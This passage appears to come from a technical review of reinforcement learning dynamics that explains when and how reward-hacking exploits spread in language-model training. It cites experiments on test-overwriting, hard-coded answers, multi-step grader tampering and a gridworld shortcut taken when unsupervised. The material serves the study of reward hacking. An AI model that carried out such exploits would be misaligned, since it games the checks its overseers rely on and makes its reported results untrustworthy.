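Policy gradient methods can be slow even without sampling noise. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) ran policy gradient with exact gradients on a problem with three actions, whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. Starting from 1%, 5% and 94%, it took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action.

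The delay follows from the gradient for each action's logit, which is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the slow case the average starts at 0.149, so the second-best action's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 0.751, more than four times the best action's rate of 0.01 × 0.851. The second-best action comes to dominate, which raises the average reward toward 0.9 and leaves the best action with an advantage of only 0.1 and a tiny probability. An honest solution that earns nearly full marks could delay a slightly better exploit in the same way.

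Problems with several connected decisions can take far longer to learn. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei et al., 2021) constructs a chain of situations, each with at most three actions, where good choices early in the chain pay off only after the policy has learned good choices elsewhere. Learning time compounds along the chain, so the number of iterations can grow faster than exponentially with the length of time over which rewards matter, even with exact gradients and a policy that starts by choosing all actions with equal probability. Natural-gradient methods avoid this problem, and the known bounds on their iteration counts do not depend on the number of situations. The example is an artificial worst case, so it proves that long delays are possible but not that they are typical of language models.

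### Six planted words

Prime Intellect's forest-story experiment is a rough test of the growth laws. Each of six runs rewarded the 1-billion-parameter model for using a different word, and Prime Intellect recorded how many training steps it took for half of the stories to contain that word. The last three columns of the table show the growth laws' predictions, each scaled to match the 18 steps observed for "midnight".

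| Word | Baseline frequency | Steps to 50% | Plain gradient | GRPO, very large groups | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 84 | 41 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 161 | 57 | 28 |

None of the laws fits every word. The natural gradient fits the common words well but predicts only 28 steps for "Tuesday". The plain gradient predicts too many steps for the rare words and too few for "forgotten". In Prime Intellect's data, the relationship seems to get steeper as the baseline falls. Halving the baseline adds about three steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean", and more than 50 between "copper" and "Tuesday". Prime Intellect instead describes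 the relationship as logarithmic above a baseline of about 1% and flatter below it.

The baselines are too uncertain to settle the matter. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, which would mean that "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. If so, the true rate for "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. Some words also fit the task more easily than others. Copper keys and copper-colored leaves suit a forest story, and rewarding "copper" hardly changed other vocabulary. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the rates of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, including "iron" by 20, as the model switched to a different type of story.

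These baselines are too high to test Prime Intellect's conclusion that no rarity threshold is safe. A baseline of 0.16% is far above one in a billion, and the growth laws predict very different growth for a one-in-a-billion word. With the scaling used in the table, such a word would reach one half in 90 steps under the natural gradient and in about 250 million under the plain gradient. At 128 rollouts per step, sampling it even once would take almost eight million steps on average. An experiment with six words and 100 steps cannot show whether a practical threshold exists for runs of ordinary length.

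Prime Intellect's claim that a hack's rarity only delays it is better supported for exploits that a run can find. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models with hints that gave away the answer and varied in complexity. Models took longer to exploit the more complex hints, but reward eventually came close to 1.0 in every condition.

The shape of the growth also agrees with the equations. In further runs that rewarded the word "silver", its frequency stayed near zero for a while, then rose to about half of responses over roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of that point, when 34% to 58% of responses contained the word. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, where both laws also predict the fastest growth.

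### Simulating the spread in 325 runs

In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues fitted a growth model to real training data. They recorded 325 GRPO runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, covering 33 training recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts. Most runs used the test-overwriting loophole. In 20 runs, the loophole was a grader that also accepted programs that passed only the examples shown in the prompt, so a model could hard-code those answers.

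For every prompt, the simulator stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It takes the starting values from rollouts of the untrained policy, then repeats these operations at each training step:

1. It selects the prompts that the recipe schedules for the step.
2. It draws a random number of correct, hacking and other rollouts for each prompt from the stored probabilities.
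3. It scores each rollout relative to the others on the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It converts these scores into changes in the logits for correct answers and hacks on every prompt, including prompts outside the current batch. Part of each change is a fixed addition, and part scales with how far the logit has already moved.
5. It smooths the changes over time, scales them by the learning rate and recalculates the probabilities.

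The strength of the effects in the fourth operation comes from fitting the model to real runs. Rare hacks seldom appear in the simulated batches, so they contribute little to the updates at first, as in the plain gradient.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight unseen recipes for the larger one. They ran each recipe ten times and simulated it 100 times. The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. The simulator also ranked the recipes well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed onsets. Both methods had zero error on one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because no run reached onset and the scoring then counted the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, the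 simulator's average error is 12.9%.

This model helps explain why the initial hacking rate alone does not determine onset. Under the plain gradient, the exploit is still rare for nearly all of the wait before onset, and a few chance early samples that double its probability halve the remaining wait. The exploit's advantage, the order of the prompts and the learning rate also differ between training recipes, so a policy that starts with more hacks can still reach onset later.

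More rollouts per prompt led to earlier onset in these experiments. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare exploit, and GRPO's normalization also gives a lone success a larger advantage in a larger group. An exploit that is the only success in its group has an advantage of 3.75 with 16 rollouts and 7.9 with 64. After averaging over the group, the expected update toward a very rare exploit is about twice as large with 64 rollouts as with 16.

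The spread of hacking between prompts can matter even more. Suppose an exploit has a propensity of one in a million on one prompt but is already common on others, and that rewarding it on those others adds 0.1 to its logit on the first prompt at every step. Its propensity on the first prompt reaches one half after about 138 steps, even if no early rollout on that prompt contained it. Because the logit rises by a constant amount per step, the waiting time grows only logarithmically with the exploit's initial rarity, as it does under the natural gradient. An exploit that works on many problems can therefore spread much faster than its rarity on any one of them suggests.

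Frequency alone does not identify the prompts that start this process. With the hard-coding loophole, faulty programs that passed only the examples were fairly common at first, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate, which fits the strong influence the simulator assigned to prompts with such shortcuts.

### Competition with honest solutions

An exploit also competes with other behaviors that earn reward. Prime Intellect tested this by keeping the hidden reward for "silver" and changing how it graded the visible writing task, which had requirements such as five sentences and no commas.

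| Grading of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task gave no usable signal, either because the model had already solved it or because it was too hard. GRPO's advantage calculation explains why. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains the word, which is worth 0.2, and the visible rewards are all equal. That response has an advantage of 2.47. If the visible rewards instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word adds only about 0.8 to the advantage, and differences in writing quality supply most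 of the signal. Prime Intellect reports one onset for each condition, so the difference between 47 and 51 steps means little, but the difference between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to chance.

An extra rule can therefore backfire. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", such as "silver". Because many ordinary words also break this rule, the visible reward stopped improving, and the model adopted "silver" even more readily.

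A solved task helps an exploit spread only if the exploit earns extra reward on it, as "silver" did. When the reward is a single pass-or-fail test, an exploit earns nothing extra on a solved task, so easy problems should protect against exploits, as they did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that easier problems gave similar protection against the test-overwriting loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times on each of several problem sets. On the hard set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, every unmonitored run learned to hack. On an easy set, where it initially solved 49%, 60% of runs learned to hack, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed the hacking rates only slightly,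 so easier data seems to have prevented some hacking as well as delaying it.

The growth equations give a possible reason. If the exploit always passes the tests, its advantage D over an honest attempt is about 0.80 on the hard set and 0.51 on the easy one. Under the plain gradient, that difference alone would make the exploit take about 1.6 times as long to spread on the easy set. The policy also gets better at the real task during training, which shrinks D further. If honest performance improves quickly enough, little advantage remains by the time the exploit becomes common enough to spread.

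The order of problems also affects when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then came together late in training, with few correct answers to compete with hacks. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' result, since they replaced hard problems with easier ones instead of postponing them. Deng and colleagues also used their simulator to choose four orders. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orders than under four standard ones.

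When an exploit and a correct solution both earn the highest available reward, training favors the more common one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved this for a softmax mixture of fixed policies trained with exact gradients, where any initial lead among the policies tied for the highest reward keeps growing. They also fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob" with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on identical questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had changed which of its existing behaviors it used.

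Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, extended the analysis to responses that share weights. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a response, q the exploit's share of accepted responses, and z the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct solutions. They derived

dz/dt = a(1 − a) · [ L + q‖s_E − s_C‖² ]

s_E is the average direction in which the weights must move to make exploits more likely, and s_C is the same for correct solutions. L is a leakage term, which is positive when favoring correct solutions over failures also favors exploits over correct solutions. The second term grows with q, so exploits contribute more to their own spread as they become more common.

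In a tabular policy with one exploit, one correct solution and one failure, L is −1 and the squared distance is 2. The bracket becomes 2q − 1, so the exploit gains on the correct solution only if q, its share of accepted responses, is already above one half. When problems share weights, the exploit can gain from a smaller share. Correct programs differ from problem to problem, but the same few lines can overwrite the tests on every problem, so rewarding the exploit on one problem may make it more likely on others, to a greater extent than rewarding a correct program helps with other problems.

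Exploits also compete with each other. In four of Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted patterns, the pattern the judge accepted less often spread first. In three of these runs, the other pattern later overtook it, crossing the exploitation threshold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. Once the first pattern made up most of each group, only something the judge accepted more often could earn an above-average reward. In the fourth run, the pattern accepted more often had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, and the first pattern remained dominant to the end.

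## How exploration shrinks as training proceeds

Reinforcing one behavior makes others less likely, so the next batch of rollouts comes from a narrower policy. A behavior can disappear from the samples this way even if the grader would have rewarded it. A policy may therefore converge on a strategy that scores well before it samples one that scores better.

### How a good strategy crowds out a better one

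A tabular policy might start by solving a problem honestly in half its rollouts, overwriting the tests in one in 1,000, and failing in the rest. As in the first example, an honest solution earns 0.98 on average and the exploit earns 1.00. Under the plain policy gradient, the honest solution's logit climbs while the exploit's barely moves, as in the slow case of Mei and colleagues. By the time the policy solves the problem honestly in 99% of rollouts, the exploit appears in only about one in 5,000. Its advantage has also shrunk, from about 0.5 over the average rollout to 0.02 over an honest solution. Under the growth law for the plain gradient, the exploit now needs about 250,000 time units to take over, up from about 2,000 at its original propensity and advantage.

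If each of the three behaviors is a single response, the policy's entropy falls from 0.70 to 0.06 nats along the way. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived when such a fall occurs. For a tabular policy with learning rate η, where A(y) is the advantage of response y, one policy-gradient step changes the entropy by approximately

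ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( ln π(y), π(y)·A(y) ), taken over the policy's own responses

When the policy's most likely responses get above-average reward, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Rewarding a rare response makes the covariance negative and raises entropy. For example, suppose a policy writes the same legitimate program in 99% of rollouts and an exploit in the other 1%. As the exploit grows to half of rollouts, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 nats, and it falls again as the exploit becomes more common than that.

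In practice, entropy usually falls. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that the covariance stayed positive throughout, with the highest values on easy prompts, where the model's confident answers were usually right. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy-lowering updates consistently outweigh entropy-raising ones under GRPO. These reductions in entropy compound because each update uses samples from a policy that the previous update already narrowed, as *ENVS* (2026) points out for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

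### A ceiling fitted from entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy on test problems. After 800 steps, both figures were above 90%. Accuracy R and average entropy per token H closely followed the curve

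R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. When entropy runs out, H is zero and exp(H) is 1, so the highest accuracy the curve allows is b − a.

Two measurements are enough to estimate the accuracy ceiling, b − a, in the curve R = b − a·e^H, where R is accuracy and H is policy entropy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that accuracy is 20% when entropy is 1.0 nats and 35% when it is 0.5 nats. Then a = 0.15/(e^1.0 − e^0.5) = 0.14 and b = 0.58, which puts the ceiling at 44%. At 0.1 nats, accuracy would be 43%, so losing the remaining entropy would add less than two percentage points. Cui and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

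This ceiling is where a run will stop if nobody intervenes, not the best the model could do. When Cui and colleagues restrained updates on the small share of tokens that reduced entropy most, Qwen2.5-32B's average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2%. They caution that other researchers saw different entropy patterns when using different models or rollouts from another policy.

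It is less clear whether low entropy causes the plateau, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings as conflicting. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared two runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy fell almost identically per step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on other benchmarks. More entropy isn't always better, either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse performance both when entropy collapses and when it explodes. In one set of runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy stayed up while accuracy only fluctuated.

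These studies mostly measure entropy per token, which can stay high when a policy words a single strategy in many ways. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that some trained models became less certain about individual tokens even as their final answers became less varied. High token entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy is still trying different strategies.

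### Why the gradient goes flat

A narrow policy also learns more slowly from the alternatives it has left. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through reward variance, which measures how much the proxy reward differs among the responses a policy gives to the same prompt:

Var = E[ (r(x, y) − mean reward on x)² ], with y drawn from π

They proved that, with exact gradients, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the average variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. This is only a lower bound, so the actual time can be far longer.

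If a policy gives one response with probability 1 − ε and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward variance is at most ε, whatever reward that response gets. A perfect response that the policy writes once in a million rollouts adds at most about a millionth to the variance, so the gradient can be almost zero even when a much better response exists.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect of reward variance by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. A stronger reward model stood in for human judgment. One of the six kept the stronger model's rankings but squeezed the scores together, so it ranked every pair of responses correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. The learned reward models ranked just 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, but their variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. Quality, as judged by the stronger model, rose much more slowly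 in training with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, starting variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward after one pass through the data. This correlation deserves some caution because there were only six models and one was built to have low variance.

GRPO offsets part of this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but this doesn't help when all the rewards in a group are identical, which happens more often as the policy narrows.

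### What a reward plateau says about the optimum

Khatri and colleagues measured plateaus at a much larger scale, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained models on mathematics problems and recorded the pass rate, meaning the share of sampled answers that were correct, on 1,000 problems held out from training. It followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

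R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_C is the pass rate after compute C, R_0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

| Run | Fitted ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain | Share of the gain after 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 97% |
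| Same model, batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 66% |
| Same model, longer responses | 0.645 | 11,272 | 66% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 90% |

The last column follows from the fitted constants. Repeated runs suggested that the ceilings have an error of about 0.02. For the batch size of 2,048, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the pass rate out to 100,000, by which point the run had made about 98% of its gain. Another 100,000 GPU-hours would bring it to about 99%.

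A policy that wrote the accepted answer to every problem would have a pass rate of 1, so a run that levels off at 0.645 is still about 0.355 below the proxy optimum on the held-out problems.

The ceiling also moved when the problems and the grader stayed the same. In an earlier version of the training recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding error had been lowering the ceiling, which no one could have known from the lower curve alone.

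A flat reward curve can mean that the policy has found the best response, that it no longer samples anything better, or that something in the training recipe is limiting the updates. When the maximum reward is unknown, the curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to past rewards also can't rule out a later jump, because an exploit too rare to have appeared has not yet affected those rewards.

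### The dispute over pass@k

If training mostly concentrates a policy on responses it already gave, the starting model might limit what the trained policy can do. Researchers have debated this using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula gives the probability of sampling an exploit at least once.

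Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has tripled the success rate of a single attempt while losing one of the two problems entirely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models did better when k was large. The trained models' reasoning was already within the range of what the starting models sampled, and six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's responses,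 did add new reasoning patterns. That fits the *Countdown-Code* result, where a few borrowed examples of cheating made later reinforcement learning much more likely to produce cheating.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tracking which verified solutions a model kept, gained or lost. Training made existing successes more reliable, but the models also lost access to some other correct solutions.

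*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, takes the other side. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities and let the model rival larger ones on some benchmarks. The training also used a KL penalty, entropy controls and policy resets, so it differed from ordinary runs in more than length. The two camps overlap, since four researchers, including Liu, co-wrote both *ProRL* and *The Invisible Leash?*.

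Whether a strategy counts as beyond the starting model depends on how many times that model is sampled. A strategy with a propensity of one in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of appearing in 256 attempts at a problem, so a pass@256 test would usually miss it. But if the strategy works on many problems, a training run of 5.3 million rollouts would sample it about 530 times even without reinforcement. The trained model could then seem to have acquired a new strategy when training had amplified a very rare one.

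Pass@k with a large k can also overstate the starting model's reasoning ability, because some answers may be correct without correct reasoning. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time.

The question was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to the question in Yue and colleagues' title for training that follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The findings are compatible if standard training usually narrows a policy, but longer runs or a different choice of problems can sometimes let it find very rare solutions. Even the more optimistic results describe an expansion of what the starting model could do, and the resulting policy can still be far from the proxy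 optimum.

### When narrowing blocks the intended solution

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that the narrowing of exploration can keep policies away from intended behavior as well as from exploits. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games from 2017, into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Each game has an observed reward, which is the proxy used in training, and a hidden score for the intended objective. All the models initially scored near the bottom on both.

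In the Boat Race game, the agent is supposed to complete laps and is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed (proxy) reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Çağatan and Zhao report that training never sampled the lap-completing policy. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and averaged 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden score. The intended behavior would therefore have scored slightly higher even on the proxy. Training locked the models into one of two strategies that earn nearly the same observed reward but behave very differently.

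The Absent Supervisor game penalizes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present. Model size mattered more in this game than Çağatan and Zhao's overall conclusion suggests. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training stopped before it fully converged. Those scores would be consistent with a 30-point penalty and a supervisor who is present half the time, if the smaller model always took the shortcut and the larger one took it only when unsupervised. If so, the larger model had come close to the proxy optimum, an observed reward of about 40, and its behavior was still unsafe. The smaller model was stuck with a strategy that scored worse on both measures.

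Island Navigation gives the clearest example of a policy stuck far below its optimum, because its observed reward and intended objective are the same. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. It loses a point with every step, and entering the water ends the game, so drowning quickly scores better than wandering without finding the goal. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water and leveled off at a poor score, although reaching the goal would have earned about 45. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored near the maximum, but its other runs did not do so reliably.

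Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to the models' initial competence, which leads them to pursue the nearest source of reward before trying alternatives. That explanation fits poorly with the models' starting scores, which were near the bottom in every game. Early reinforcement of whichever strategy first outscored the rest of its group would explain the results just as well, especially with only four episodes per group.

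They also tried several remedies. Giving credit for individual moves did not help, nor did showing the model more of its own history. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A small entropy bonus did not remove the exploits, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. The bonus encourages variation in individual tokens, but completing a lap requires the agent to follow an unfamiliar route for many moves in a row.

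## Exploits that need several steps

An exploit can require a long series of actions, like a lap in the Boat Race game. An agent might have to find the grading script, get permission to change it, lower the pass mark, restart the grader and submit a worthless program before it earns any extra reward.

Suppose an exploit consists of k actions in a fixed order, and the policy takes each one with probability p, independently of the others. One rollout then contains the whole exploit with probability

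P = p^k

For k = 5 and p = 0.01, this is one in ten billion. If only the last action is rewarded, the policy needs about ten billion rollouts on average to get any reward from the exploit. A run of 5.3 million rollouts, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would have a 0.05% chance of containing the exploit.

Now suppose each action earns some extra reward as soon as the policy takes it. The first action appears after about 100 rollouts. Once training has made it routine, the second appears after about 100 more, and so on, for a total of about 500 rollouts across the five actions. Making an action routine takes more rollouts than sampling it once, but even if each action needed 100,000, the total would be 500,000, which is 20,000 times fewer than ten billion.

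| Actions in the exploit | Average rollouts until the first reward if only the last action pays | Total of the waits if every action pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 500 |
| 10 | 100 billion billion | 1,000 |

A ten-action exploit with intermediate rewards is easier to find than a two-action exploit without them, so intermediate rewards matter more than length. Length also matters little when the policy already takes each action often. If it takes each of five actions 90% of the time, all five occur together in 59% of rollouts.

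An agent's actions are rarely independent. An agent that has opened the grading script is more likely to edit it, and one that plans an exploit in its written reasoning may carry out all the steps together. If the first action has a probability of 1% and each of the four later ones follows half the time, the exploit appears on average once in 1,600 rollouts.

### Partial credit in language models

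*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) analyzes the same problem for legitimate tasks. It considers a task with n intermediate results, where the policy reaches each result with probability p once it has the prerequisites. When only the final answer earns reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient is proportional to p^(n/2). Averaging over N rollouts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so the number of rollouts needed grows as 1/p^n, as in the exploit example. When each intermediate result earns credit, the ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under the paper's assumptions, and it can improve as tasks get longer.

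They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic mathematics problems that required chains of calculations. A Gemini model counted how many of the reference solution's intermediate results each response reached.

| Length of the chain | Success before training | Reward for the final answer only | Credit for intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 41.5% |
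| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 19.1% |

Partial credit made little difference on short problems but a large difference on problems of length 16. Fu and colleagues also trained a larger model on problems it had failed in all 16 attempts. With responses limited to 4,000 tokens, the model never earned reward for a final answer, so all its reward came from intermediate results. Training still improved its performance in later tests that allowed 16,000 tokens.

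Intermediate rewards help only if they lead toward the final one. On the shortest problems, rewarding each segment for logical consistency gave a success rate of 32.9%, less than half the rate from rewarding the final answer alone. A policy can also learn to collect partial credit without finishing. Fu and colleagues prevent this by giving any response that reaches the goal full credit for every intermediate result, so no unfinished response can earn more.

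The same applies to exploits. Developers add intermediate rewards to encourage honest progress, and these rewards help the policy find a multi-step exploit only if the exploit's early actions happen to earn them too. But according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), every added reward component gives the policy something else to exploit, and sparse rewards are harder to hack. Sparse rewards therefore make both long exploits and long honest solutions hard to find.

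### Episode length, discounting and credit assignment

Episode length limits how many actions an exploit can contain. A longer episode also gives the agent more chances to start the exploit, but this helps much less than intermediate rewards do. If the five-action exploit could start at any of 100 points in an episode, its probability would rise only from one in ten billion to about one in 100 million.

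Discounting reduces a reward that arrives t actions later to γ^t of its full value, where γ is the discount factor. After 100 actions, this is 37% for γ = 0.99 and 0.003% for γ = 0.9. A low discount factor can therefore make a slow exploit worthless even after the policy has found it. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that training on language-model tasks with automatic checks typically uses γ = 1 and gives reward only at the end of an episode. With γ = 1, discounting does not discourage slow exploits.

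A reward given only at the end also doesn't show which actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If five of an agent's 50 actions form an exploit, GRPO reinforces the other 45 just as strongly. The effect on irrelevant actions averages out over many rewarded rollouts, but a rare exploit produces few of them. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tries to solve this by having the language model itself judge afterwards which steps mattered. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) cites that work as showing that methods like GRPO estimate the value of individual steps inaccurately when rewards are sparse.

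Shared credit has one effect that favors the exploit, because a single sighting reinforces all its actions at once. If each action has its own logit and the exploit's reward advantage is D, the plain policy gradient gives

dP/dt ≈ kDP², when p is small

A five-action exploit therefore spreads about five times as fast as a one-action exploit with the same propensity P, but this is a small gain when P is one in ten billion.

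### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure of how far ahead an agent must look for simple exploration to work. In an environment with A possible actions at each of T steps, there are A^T action sequences, and in the worst case an algorithm has to try about half of them. Their measure comes from a much simpler procedure:

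1. From the current state, try every sequence of k actions.
2. Finish each sequence m times with random actions and average the total rewards.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then repeat from the next state.

This takes T²·A^k·m steps of experience, which equals T²·A^H if

H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which the procedure has at least a 50% chance of finding the optimal policy. When only one sequence of T actions earns reward, H is about T. For the five-action exploit with 100 equally likely actions at each step, H is about 5, and A^H is ten billion, as before. When every correct action earns reward, H hardly depends on T.

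H also stays low if the environment adds up those rewards and gives the total at the end. Random continuations still score better on average after a good first action, so the procedure can detect it. An exploit can therefore be easy to find even when the grader gives a single final score, as long as an incomplete version of the exploit raises that score. This is true of a grader that awards points for each test passed, but not of one that requires every test to pass.

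In 2023, Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 small environments based on Atari and other games. PPO found the optimal policy within five million steps in only 95 of them. It succeeded in 80 of the 104 where looking one action ahead was enough, but in only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, higher than any of the older theoretical bounds they compared. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extended the idea to environments with random outcomes.

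The effective horizon H also depends on the exploration policy. Replacing random actions with a pretrained policy changes H, and the new values predicted how much pretraining would help PPO. A language model strongly favors some actions from the start, so an exploit that random exploration would take a very long time to find may have a short effective horizon for the model. Nobody can calculate that horizon directly, because doing so requires a complete table of the environment. The theory also leaves out generalization between similar situations.

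### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is an early example of reinforcement learning finding multi-step exploits. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents. Hiders earned +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers could not move and nobody earned reward. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so.

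| Strategy | Total episodes before it appeared | Earlier behavior it built on |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase | Early in training | – |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million | Staying out of sight |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into forts | About 100 million | Chasing and moving objects |
| Hiders lock the ramps far away | About 110 million | Moving and locking boxes |
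| Seekers "surf" on boxes into forts | About 380 million | Climbing ramps |
| Hiders lock all the boxes first | Later, count not stated | Locking boxes and ramps |

In box surfing, a seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, grabbed it and moved. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the box moved with the seeker on top. Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy to emerge.

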